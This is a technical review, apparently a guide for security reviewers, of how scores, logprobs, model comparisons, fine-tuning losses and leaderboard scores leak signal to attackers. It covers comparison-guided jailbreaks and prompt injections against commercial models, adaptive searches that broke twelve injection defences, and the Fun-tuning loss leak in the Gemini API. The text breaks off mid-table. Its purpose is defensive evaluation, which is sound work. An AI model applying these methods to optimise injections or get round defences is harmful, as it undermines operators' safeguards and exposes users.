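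Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated gradients from scores. For each number in the image, the attacker sends one query with that number slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered. If f is the attacker's loss, calculated from the returned scores, and h is the size of the change, the slope for number i is approximately

(f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)) / 2h

The attacker then moves the number in whichever direction lowers the loss. An image for Inception v3, one of the public networks, contains 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, so estimating the whole gradient once, at two queries per number, takes 536,406 queries. ZOO uses fewer queries by searching over a coarse 32 × 32 pattern, which it enlarges to cover the image, and by updating only 128 numbers at a time. Even so, the team allowed up to 192,000 slope estimates per image, or 384,000 queries. The attack succeeded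 on 88.9 per cent of 150 images. A white-box attack with the true gradients succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating slopes. The method draws a square at a random position in the image and shifts the colours inside it by the maximum amount allowed. The attacker keeps the square if it lowers the correct label's score relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong label, and otherwise discards it. The squares become smaller as the search proceeds. The attacker needs to learn only whether each change helped, not how much each pixel matters.

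The attack succeeded on 99.7 per cent of images for Inception v3, with a median of 24 queries. For another network, VGG-16, the median was one query. At least half of the successful attacks on VGG-16 therefore needed no search guided by the returned scores, because the striped pattern the method starts with was enough to change the label.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) shows how to get a direction from labels alone. The attacker starts with a version of the image so noisy that the classifier gets it wrong, then repeatedly halves the distance to the original until the image lies almost exactly on the boundary where the label changes. The attacker then applies tiny random nudges, which push the image to one side or the other, and gets the direction by adding up the nudges that kept the wrong label and subtracting those that restored the right one.

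Suppose that an image had only two numbers and that the attacker tried four nudges: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If the first two kept the wrong label and the last two restored the right one, the sum is

(1, 1) + (−1, 1) − (1, −1) − (−1, −1) = (0, 4)

The first number cancels out, and the attacker learns that raising the second leads away from the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by again halving the distance to the original, and usually ends up closer to the original than before. The team used 100 nudges in the first round and more in later ones.

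In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Distance" is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with each pixel value as a coordinate.

| Attack | Output | Network | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Inception v3 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% success, average distance 1.2 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Inception v3 | Median 24 | 99.7% success, no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 |
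| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-50 | Median 11 | 100% success, same limit |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Median largest pixel change 0.057 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | ResNet-50 | 20,000 | Median distance 0.84 |

The two attacks on ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison between scores and labels. With scores, the median image needed 11 queries for the attack to succeed while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. With only labels, 1,000 queries were not quite enough. Access to scores thus reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 100, similar to the largest reductions that Tramèr and colleagues found when copying classifiers. However, the experiments used different images, and the label-only attack was designed to minimize the change, while Square Attack stopped once it succeeded within its limit.

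The choice of search method can matter as much as access to scores. Using only labels, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries, while ZOO averaged 1.2 with scores and up to 384,000 queries. The attacks were tested on different networks, but two years of better methods seem to have more than made up for the missing scores. Part of the improvement came from using information from small input changes that restored the correct label, which the earlier label-only method, Boundary Attack, discarded. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median distance was 36.86 and HopSkipJumpAttack's was 9.75.

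Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared several attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to resist small changes. Each attack received the classifier's scores and could make 10,000 queries per image. When changes were limited to a straight-line distance of 2.5, SignHunter left the classifier with 94.9 per cent accuracy, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent. SignHunter failed because the version used for this type of limit tried only a narrow set of possible changes. A reviewer who relied on it would have reported that the scores were almost useless to an attacker. A white-box attack, which had full access to the model, still left 36 per cent accuracy after 100 restarts, so even full access does not guarantee a strong test.

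Average query counts can also mislead because they usually leave out failed attacks. In a test on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5 per cent of images and Square Attack on only 7.1 per cent. Square Attack's average therefore included many difficult images that SimBA's did not. On the images that every attack in the comparison solved, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Comparing success rates at the same query limit avoids this problem because it counts every failure.

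### Comparisons in words

Many services built on language models return text without scores or logprobs. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker can still get a signal from the model's own comparisons. They began with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images and text, because they could check its answers against its logits.

They first ran Square Attack with the real logits and, at each step, asked the model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the image contained the object. Almost all the answers were 0, 5 or 95. A search cannot use these ratings because most squares change the logit too little to change the rating. The team then showed the model two versions of an image and asked which was less likely to contain the object. These answers tended to agree with the logits. The model sometimes chose the worse version, but only when the two were close. More often it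 rejected a change that would have helped, which wastes a query but doesn't undo earlier progress.

For the main experiment, the team took 57 ImageNet photographs that every target model recognised. It allowed 1,000 queries per photograph and a change of up to 32/255 (about 0.125) in each pixel value, which is two and a half times the limit in the Square Attack tests. An attack succeeded if the model answered that the object was not in the picture. Some runs started from the original photograph, and others from a "transferred" image that the team had first altered to fool three open surrogate models. The table gives success rates as percentages, and a dash means that the model did not provide logprobs.

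| Target model | Comparisons only | Logprobs only | Transferred image only | Transferred image, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3 | 93.0 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 96.5 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4 | 82.5 | 75.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3 | 45.6 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1 | 10.5 | 63.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
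| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | – | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | – | 35.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | – | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | – | 31.6 | 64.9 |

The comparisons helped most against Claude Opus 4, where success rose from 31.6 per cent with transferred images alone to 64.9 per cent, or from 18 photographs to 37. It is unclear how much of this gain came from Claude's answers, because the team reports no random-signal control for the images. If random answers had led the attack to accept half of the proposed squares, it would have added several hundred squares to an image already close to fooling some models, and this alone might have changed the verdict on a few photographs.

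The smallest Qwen model provides a partial check. It kept choosing the first of the two images even when the team swapped them, so its answers contained almost no information. Adding comparisons to the transferred images did not improve the attack's success rate against it. But if a model always chooses the current image, the attack never accepts a change, so this is closer to a run with no search than to a control with random signals.

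Where logprobs were available, they usually guided the search much better than comparisons did. On GPT-4o mini they raised success from 50.8 to 87.7 per cent, so an operator could have made this attack considerably harder by withholding them. The paper says that logprobs substantially increased success on all the models tested, but its results for the larger Llama model show 10.5 per cent success with logprobs and 28.1 per cent with comparisons. Logprobs contain much more detail than comparisons, so the search probably used them poorly on that model.

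Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at making comparisons. The Qwen results support this, with the attack's success rate rising from 5.3 to 21.0 to 47.4 per cent as the models get larger. But the results for the two Llama models differ by only one photograph. Haiku 3.5, the smallest of the Claude models, was the easiest of them to fool, at 45.6 per cent, compared with 14.0 for Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3 for Opus 4. GPT-5 mini was also harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini.

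With logprobs, the attack fooled the smallest Qwen model 93.0 per cent of the time and the largest 82.5 per cent, so the small model's vision was no more reliable. It was safer from the comparison attack mainly because it could not answer the comparison question. So a model probably needs a certain level of ability before its comparisons help an attacker. Above that level, other differences between models may matter more.

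The team also tested comparisons on text attacks. In 56 prompt-injection cases, comparisons were about as useful as logprobs against GPT-4o, where the success rate rose from 23.2 per cent before the search to 75.0 per cent with comparisons and 76.8 per cent with logprobs. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, which offers no logprobs, comparisons raised it from 26.8 to 62.5 per cent. In 50 jailbreak cases against GPT-4.1 mini, with up to 200 queries each, the success rate was 98 per cent with comparisons and 56 per cent with logprobs. The logprob search had rewarded inputs that made the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable word, and the team suspects that this triggered the model's defences. A detailed output can therefore look less dangerous than a crude one if the tester chooses the wrong quantity to maximise.

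An operator cannot prevent these attacks by removing numbers from the response alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse comparisons that would guide an attack, and watching for long runs of similar queries. GPT-4o mini already refused to make the comparisons in the jailbreak tests, which left the search without a signal. But a general refusal would inconvenience the many legitimate users who ask models to compare texts or images. The team informed OpenAI and Anthropic before submitting the paper.

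### Twelve defences against a stronger search

Weak searches also affect the evaluation of defences. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had mostly used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues instead used *adaptive attackers*, who know the defence and change their method to suit it. These attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

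Some of the defences added instructions reminding the model of its task, some trained the model on known attacks, and some used a separate filter. Two relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker. One of these, MELON, reruns the model with a different task and checks whether it attempts the same actions. The automated search beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases without knowing its design and in 95 per cent once it had the details, although the output available to the attacker was the same both times.

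An automated search attacked eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a model uses tools such as email. It could make up to 800 queries per case. The table shows some of the success rates for two of the underlying models and the median number of queries used in successful attacks.

| Defence | Underlying model | Fixed attack | Automated search | Median queries |
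|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard (a filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

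The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence would have appeared perfect against it on that model. The automated search broke the same undefended model in three-quarters of cases. The PIGuard filter held up better than most defences, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 per cent of its legitimate tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without it.

The search also needed a score, because with label-only feedback it would have been little better than random guessing. The team used a second language model to read the target's visible responses and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. An attacker can do the same with any service that returns text. Against the filters, the search also received each filter's confidence score and verdict. The team was testing defences rather than outputs, so the results do not isolate how much the confidence score contributed.

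Human attackers collectively did better than even this automated search. The team held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans because it counts many people as a single attacker and the search had only one run per scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios solved 75 per cent.

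The competition also shows why the share of successful attempts is a poor measure when the attackers differ. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence, and 23.8 per cent succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The rate depends on who submits, how practised they are and how often they repeat an attempt that already works.

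The team excluded defences that make the model choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, such a defence was certain to stop the attack, however good the attacker's feedback, because the attacker's text arrived too late to change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read a message before it can decide what to do.

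When a search succeeds with the real output and fails with random numbers, the reviewer has good evidence that the output helps. When both runs fail, the zero difference between them is little evidence that the output doesn't help, because the search may have been too weak to use it. Before relying on such a result, the reviewer should try the search on a version of the system known to be vulnerable. The fixed attack on AgentDojo would have failed this test on GPT-5 Mini.

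## Reviewing a fine-tuning service

To use a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads pairs, each containing an input and the answer the model should give, and usually chooses a few settings. The *batch size* is the number of pairs the service processes before it adjusts the model. The *learning rate* determines how large each adjustment is, and the number of *epochs* is the number of passes through the data. Each adjustment is called a step, and the service reports the loss for each one. A job with 1,000 pairs, a batch size of 4 and one epoch takes 250 steps and returns 250 losses.

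Developers need this report because a training job can finish without an error and still produce a bad model. Fireworks AI, which hosts a fine-tuning service, tells customers that a falling loss is normal, a rising loss may mean the learning rate is too high, and a flat loss may mean the model is not learning. Many services also measure the loss on a validation set, a second set of pairs that they do not train on. If the loss falls on the training set but rises on the validation set, the model is *overfitting*, or learning the particular examples instead of the task. Without these numbers, the customer would have to pay for the whole job and test the finished model to discover these problems.

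A provider that has removed logprobs from its ordinary responses may still return much the same information through its fine-tuning service, because the loss the service reports is calculated from logprobs.

### A job that trains nothing

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues found this leak in the Gemini API, Google's interface for developers. The API did not return logprobs, but its fine-tuning service accepted learning rates as low as about 10⁻⁴⁵. In simplified form, each training step changes every parameter of the model as follows:

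new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The slope shows how the loss responds to that parameter. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter of 0.5 becomes 0.498. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴⁵, the change is far too small for the computer to register, so the parameter stays at 0.5. The job then trains nothing, but it still returns the original model's loss at each step. The team checked this by submitting the same data at many learning rates, and the reported losses were identical between 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻¹³.

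With a batch size of 1, each loss belonged to a single pair. The service shuffled the pairs before training, so the losses came back in a different order. But it used the same shuffle for every job of a given size, so the team could work it out once for each size and undo it from then on. The team's reconstruction put 7 to 8 per cent of the losses in the wrong place, which mattered little because the losses were already noisy.

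The noise came from the way Google calculated the loss, which it did not document. The team compared the losses with average logprobs from Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, and inferred that

reported loss = K(x) − (sum of the logprobs of the answer's tokens)

where K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the input x. An attacker who compares two inputs cares only about the second term. Suppose that K is 12.0 for one input and the second term contributes 4.3, for a total of 16.3. For another input the two parts are 12.5 and 3.9, for a total of 16.4. The second input is closer to the attacker's goal, but its reported loss is higher.

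Such mistakes become rarer as the answer gets longer, because the second term grows and K does not. For long answers, the team found that the loss correlated almost perfectly with the logprobs. For two-word answers, the team compared ten variants of a question at a time. The variant with the lowest loss was not always the best, but it was usually among the best few, so the loss could guide the optimisation even for short answers.

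### How much the loss helped

The team tested the attack on 40 prompt-injection cases from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. In each case, a web page, a piece of code or another document contained an instruction from the attacker, for example to give the user a false answer. The team kept the instruction and searched for surrounding text that would make the model more likely to follow it.

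A case took 90 fine-tuning calls with 1,000 pairs each, which gave the search 90,000 losses. A call took about 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a case took 15 hours on the first model and 60 on the second. The fine-tuning calls were free, so the team paid only for the ordinary requests it used to check whether the attack worked. These cost 18 cents per case on 1.0 Pro and 2 cents on 1.5 Flash, or about $8 for all 40 cases on both models.

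GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. The questions supplied with PurpleLlama were too lenient, because some checked only whether the response contained the attacker's false answer. A response that warned the user about the trick could therefore count as a successful attack. The team rewrote the questions so that an attack succeeded only if the response followed the instruction without mentioning it.

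The team ran a random-signal control on both models and tested the text developed on one model against others. The table gives success rates as percentages. The last column shows the difference, in percentage points, between the success rates with the real loss and with the control.

| Developed on | Tried on | No search | Control | Real loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 | 20.7 |
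| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 21.5 |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5 | 45.0 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5 | 53.0 | 63.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5 | 55.5 | 60.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 3.5 |

On the two models the team attacked directly, the loss added about 21 percentage points (eight to nine of the 40 cases). Without the control, the loss would have seemed to add 38 to 40 points.

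The loss probably helped, but 21 points may overstate its effect. With 40 cases per run, a difference of this size is only about twice its standard error, if the runs are treated as independent. The control also seems to vary a good deal from run to run. The control text developed on 1.5 Flash succeeded on 1.0 Pro 71.5 per cent of the time, ten points more than the control text developed on 1.0 Pro. If the control developed on 1.0 Pro had done that well, the loss would have added only about ten points there.

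The control was also much faster. Both searches had the same number of rounds, but the control needed no fine-tuning calls and finished a case in 15 minutes. The real search took 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. In that time, an attacker without access to the loss could have repeated the control 60 times on 1.0 Pro or 240 times on 1.5 Flash. The control's success rate on 1.0 Pro hardly rose from one round to the next, so repeating it might not have helped much, but the team did not test this.

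The loss helped less when the attacker tried the text on a different model. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the test, the transferred attack succeeded only slightly more often than the control (86.5 against 82.5 per cent). Nearly any text around the instruction seems to have worked on that model, so the loss could add little. This does not explain the result on 1.0 Pro, where the control for text developed on 1.5 Flash failed more than a quarter of the time, yet the real loss raised the success rate by only half a percentage point. The success rates support the claim in *Fun-tuning* that the attack transfers well between Gemini models, but in most cases the controls transferred nearly as well. The leak is therefore most useful to an attacker who can fine-tune the model the victim uses.

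The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Instructions to send the user to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10 per cent of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20 per cent on 1.0 Pro, possibly because Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Instructions to misreport a program's output worked 40 per cent of the time on 1.5 Flash and 80 per cent on 1.0 Pro. Instructions for every other kind of goal worked more than 60 per cent of the time on both models.

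### Google's fix and its cost

The team told Google about the leak in November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. Google described part of the fix as "capping the learning rate to a value that would rule out small perturbations". Despite the word "capping", this change raised the minimum learning rate, from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0.001. Google also raised the minimum batch size from 1 to 4.

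With a learning rate of at least 0.001, each step changes the model, so the losses from one job describe a series of slightly different models. The first loss describes the model before any changes, because training normally calculates the loss before adjusting the model. Requiring at least four pairs per batch makes this first loss less useful, because it is now an average. If one of four new inputs lowers its own loss by 0.4, the average falls by only 0.1, and the attacker cannot tell which input caused the drop. The batch minimum would be a weak defence by itself, because the attacker chooses all four pairs and can plan the comparison.

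If the two limits together leave the attacker with one useful loss per job, a search that needs 90,000 losses would take 90,000 jobs, or about two months for a single case at one minute per job. This is only an estimate. *Fun-tuning* quotes Google's description of the fix but does not report a new attempt at the attack.

Honest customers lost some control over training. Small learning rates often make training more stable, and the best rate depends on the size of the dataset. According to *Hyperparameters Class*, a reference page for an unofficial programming library, the Gemini API's default rate was 0.001 or 0.0002, depending on the number of examples. The lower default is a fifth of the new minimum, so the fix seems to have excluded a rate that Google had considered suitable for some jobs. The page also lists default batch sizes of 4 and 16, so the batch minimum would have affected only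 customers who had chosen a smaller size.

*Fun-tuning* argues that limits on training settings are unlikely to work as a general defence because they make the service less useful. This is unconvincing for the most extreme settings, since nobody can train a model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴⁵. The difficulty is with somewhat higher rates. In January 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service began to reject learning-rate multipliers (which scale a rate chosen by the provider) below 10⁻⁵, having previously accepted 10⁻³¹. Few customers would miss such small multipliers, but a multiplier of 10⁻⁵ might still change the model so little that the losses are effectively those of the original. Each provider has to test what its own minimum should be.

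### A checklist

The reviewer can test most of the conditions behind the Gemini leak with an ordinary customer account.

| Question | Test | Gemini API before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does every job change the model? | Submit the same data at several learning rates, including the lowest accepted, and look for identical losses | No, not at rates below about 10⁻¹³ |
| How many different pairs does each loss cover? | Try the smallest batch, and see whether copies of one pair count towards the minimum | One |
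| Can the customer match losses to pairs? | Submit two jobs of the same size and compare the order of the losses | Yes, because the shuffle never changed |
| How closely does the loss follow the logprobs? | Compare it with logprobs from the provider's internal tools | Almost perfectly for long answers, roughly for short ones |
| How precise is the loss? | Read the raw API response as well as the chart | Five decimal places |
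| What limits the number of jobs? | Add up the price, the waiting time and the limits per account | Mainly time; jobs were free |
| Do other people rely on the same model? | Compare the models open to fine-tuning with those in use elsewhere | Yes |

The first test matters most, and a provider should repeat it whenever it adds a model or changes its training software. If the losses are identical at two learning rates, the model is not changing at either. If they differ slightly, the model is changing, but the losses may still be close enough to the original model's to guide a search. The reviewer can check this by ranking a set of inputs by their reported losses and comparing that ranking with the one from the original model's log-probabilities.

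Correcting only one weakness may not be enough. A fresh shuffle for every job would have had almost no effect on honest customers, but an attacker could still have submitted one pair per job. That would have slowed the attack considerably, because each job takes between a few seconds and several minutes to start. *Fun-tuning* also describes a way to match losses to pairs under a fresh shuffle, though it yields fewer useful losses per job.

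The validation set needs the same tests. The service does not train on it, so a high learning rate does little to obscure a validation loss that the service measures before or soon after training begins. If the service accepts a validation set with a single pair, the validation loss is the loss on that pair. Requiring a minimum number of distinct pairs would prevent this.

Screening the training data is a less reliable defence. Providers scan uploads for harmful content, but a customer can encode the text to hide its purpose, and a prompt-injection example may look like an ordinary question about a document.

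### What services allow now

The service the team attacked no longer offers fine-tuning. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, no model in the API has supported it since Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025, about a month after the fix. Google still offers fine-tuning to businesses through its cloud platform.

On that platform, customers can set the number of epochs, the size of the trainable part of the model and a learning-rate multiplier, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. They cannot set the batch size. The guide recommends a lower multiplier to avoid overfitting and gives no minimum. The metrics it lists for customers tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash include the total loss at each step and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. In 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced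 a preview of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*Fun-tuning* listed this platform, then called Vertex AI, as accepting multipliers down to 10⁻⁴⁵ and using a fixed shuffle, but the team could not recheck this in April 2025. It is unclear from Google's guide whether the platform still does either. The automatic batch size may prevent the leak if it is always large enough. A reviewer could test this with very small jobs.

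OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of some OpenAI models on its own cloud.

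Some providers publish limits that exclude near-zero learning rates or single-example batches. Fireworks AI accepts learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and Amazon's cloud service requires a batch size between 16 and 512, according to AWS's *RFTHyperParameters*. Both limits apply to reinforcement fine-tuning, which is a different form of training. A reviewer can test whether a service enforces its published range, but neither limit proves that a service is safe, because a short job at a low rate may still change the model very little.

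### Grader scores in reinforcement fine-tuning

In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a *grader*, which may be a program or a judge model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The customer therefore receives scores, or *rewards*, for answers the model wrote, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives a loss on answers the customer chose.

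Some services return a score for each answer, while others mainly show averages. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes training rewards as averages over each step, with a separate average for each grader if the customer combines several. The service also tested the model at regular intervals on a validation set of up to 1,000 prompts and recorded each prompt, answer and grader output. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a separate function that ran a grader without training a model and returned the reward and its components. OpenAI planned to retire o4-mini, the only model its reinforcement service supported, in October 2026, and the tool that displayed the individual results in November.

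Fireworks AI shows customers a table of individual prompts, responses and rewards. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes average rewards for each step and scores from regular evaluation runs on the validation data. Its service supports o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* describes charts of training and evaluation rewards. Since September 2026, Google Cloud has also let customers test a reward function on sample prompts before they start a job. Amazon's console displays reward scores, accuracy and loss over time, according to AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026). A reinforcement fine-tuning loss may not measure the same thing as a supervised loss, so the reviewer has to find out how the service calculates it before comparing the two.

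An individual grader score usually helps an attacker less than a supervised loss does, because a pass-or-fail grader returns zero until the model writes the unwanted answer. OpenAI warns customers about the same limitation, noting that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot teach a model a task at which it never succeeds. A judge model that gives partial credit provides more guidance, but an attacker can get such guidance without a fine-tuning service by grading the target model's ordinary answers, as Nasr and colleagues did.

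Hiding these scores would therefore make the service much less useful to honest customers and only slightly more secure. Developers use the scores to find prompts on which the grader is too strict or too lenient and to catch reward hacking, both of which an average can conceal.

Returning scores is riskier when the person who receives them did not write the grader. Suppose a company lets outside contractors tune a model against its private grader, which contains reference answers they are not supposed to see. The contractors could use individual scores to search for answers that satisfy the grader, and they could use separate scores for its components to see which part to work on. The reviewer should ask who wrote the grader, what it contains that the customer does not already know, and whether the customer can run it on any text without starting a training job.

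The reviewer should also examine the provider's own safety check. OpenAI's service tests each finished model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. It tells the customer which categories failed so that an honest developer can correct the training data. A customer trying to get a harmful model approved can use the same report to decide what to change. This search is slow because each attempt requires a training job and returns at most 13 pass-or-fail results. A numerical score for each category would also show whether a failed attempt had come closer to passing, so the reviewer should check that the raw job records contain only the pass-or-fail results.

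## Running tests and leaderboards that report scores

Competition and benchmark organisers have much the same problem as providers of fine-tuning services. Participants make faster progress if they can see how well each attempt did, but the score comes from a test set whose correct answers, or *labels*, should stay secret. Each score contains some information about the labels, so a participant who submits often enough can learn to do well on those test items without getting better at the task.

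Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits the test set in two. Participants download all the test questions and upload their answers. Kaggle scores one part immediately and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It saves the other part for a private leaderboard, which appears at the end and decides the prizes. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that the split protects the final ranking but does not keep the public one accurate.

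### Reading labels from a loss

Suppose that every label is 1 or 0 and that participants submit, for each item, the probability p that the label is 1. A common score is the *log-loss*, calculated like a language model's loss but with labels in place of tokens. For n items with labels y, it works out as

n × loss = −Σ log(1 − pᵢ) − Σ yᵢ logit(pᵢ)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the raw number that corresponds to p when there are only two outcomes. The participant chose every p and can calculate the first sum. The second sum adds up the logits of the items whose label is 1, so it is the only part that depends on the labels.

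An attacker submits the probabilities 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982 for three items. Their logits are 1, 2 and 4, and the sum of −ln(1 − p) over the three items is 7.458. If the leaderboard shows a mean log loss of 0.81945, three times the loss is 2.458, so the logits of the items with label 1 must add up to 7.458 − 2.458 = 5. Only 1 and 4 add up to 5, so the labels are 1, 0, 1. Because each logit is twice the one before, all eight possible sets of labels have different sums, and one submission always reveals all three labels.

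In a larger test, the participant gives all the remaining items a probability of 0.5, which adds the same known amount to the loss whatever their labels are. The number of labels one submission can reveal depends on how many decimals the site shows and how extreme a probability it accepts. If a test has 512 items and the site shows the loss to five decimals and accepts probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁵, the participant can read 13 labels per submission and would need 40 submissions to read them all.

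Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used a version of this attack in a real competition to sort medical images of the cervix into three categories. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day. Having three categories makes it harder to find probabilities that give each combination of labels a distinct sum, so Whitehill searched for them by computer, decoding four labels per submission at first and six later. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in the first-stage test set with fewer than 100 submissions. Without training a classifier, Whitehill reached a loss of 0.00000 and tied with several others for fourth place out of 848.

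In the second stage, the organisers enlarged the test set but kept the original 512 images in it. The public leaderboard still scored only those images, and Whitehill's perfect score stayed on it for about two weeks. The final ranking, which decided $100,000 in prizes, covered the whole set. Whitehill had submitted equal probabilities for the other three-quarters of the images and fell to 225th. That was still ahead of 623 contenders, partly because the final ranking also counted the leaked images. Whitehill recommends ranking participants only on items that the leaderboard has never scored.

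Coarser scores slow this attack down but do not stop it. If the site showed two decimals and accepted only probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, one label could change the loss on 512 items by at most 0.009, which is less than the 0.01 step between displayed scores. But a participant can still learn one label per submission by choosing a probability for which the two possible labels give losses that round to different scores.

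### Combining random guesses

Many leaderboards show only accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that also works on these leaderboards. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) uses a slightly different version that is easier to calculate.

On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, a participant who answers at random gets about 500 right, but rarely exactly 500. If a list of answers scores 48.7 per cent, the participant reverses every answer to get a list that would score 51.3 per cent. Reversing every list that scores below half raises the average score to 51.26 per cent. After 400 submissions, the participant takes the majority answer for each item. On a typical item, about 205 of the 400 lists are right, with a standard deviation of about 10. The expected number of right answers is therefore half a standard deviation above 200, and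 the majority is right about 69 per cent of the time.

In general, with k submissions and n scored items, the expected accuracy is about

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below x standard deviations above its mean. On new items the accuracy is 50 per cent, since the scores contained no information about them.

The table compares this with a simpler method, in which the participant changes one answer at a time and checks whether accuracy rises or falls. Both columns are for 1,000 scored items.

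| Submissions | Majority vote | One answer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 400 | 69% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 79% | Almost 100% |

In Zheng's simulation, the score rose from 50 to about 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions, which agrees with the middle column. Changing one answer at a time looks better in the long run, but it needs very precise scores, since one answer in 1,000 changes the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. It also wastes submissions on items that the public leaderboard does not score. The majority vote has neither problem, and Blum and Hardt proved that it still works if the displayed scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or about three percentage points for 1,000 items.

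Showing only ranks does not solve the problem either. Zheng considers a participant who submits a list of answers from one account and the same list with one answer changed from another. If the second account ranks higher, the changed answer is correct. Exact ranks thus reveal which of two submissions is better, much as the models in Zhang and colleagues' work compared two images. Zheng therefore recommends giving participants with nearly equal scores the same rank.

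### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, shows participants a new score only when it clearly beats their previous best. The organiser sets a margin, for example one percentage point. The leaderboard then handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the accuracy on the scored items.
2. It compares the result with the score already on display.
3. If the new accuracy is higher by more than the margin, it displays that accuracy, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
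4. Otherwise it displays the old score again.

| Submission | Accuracy | Score displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 70% |
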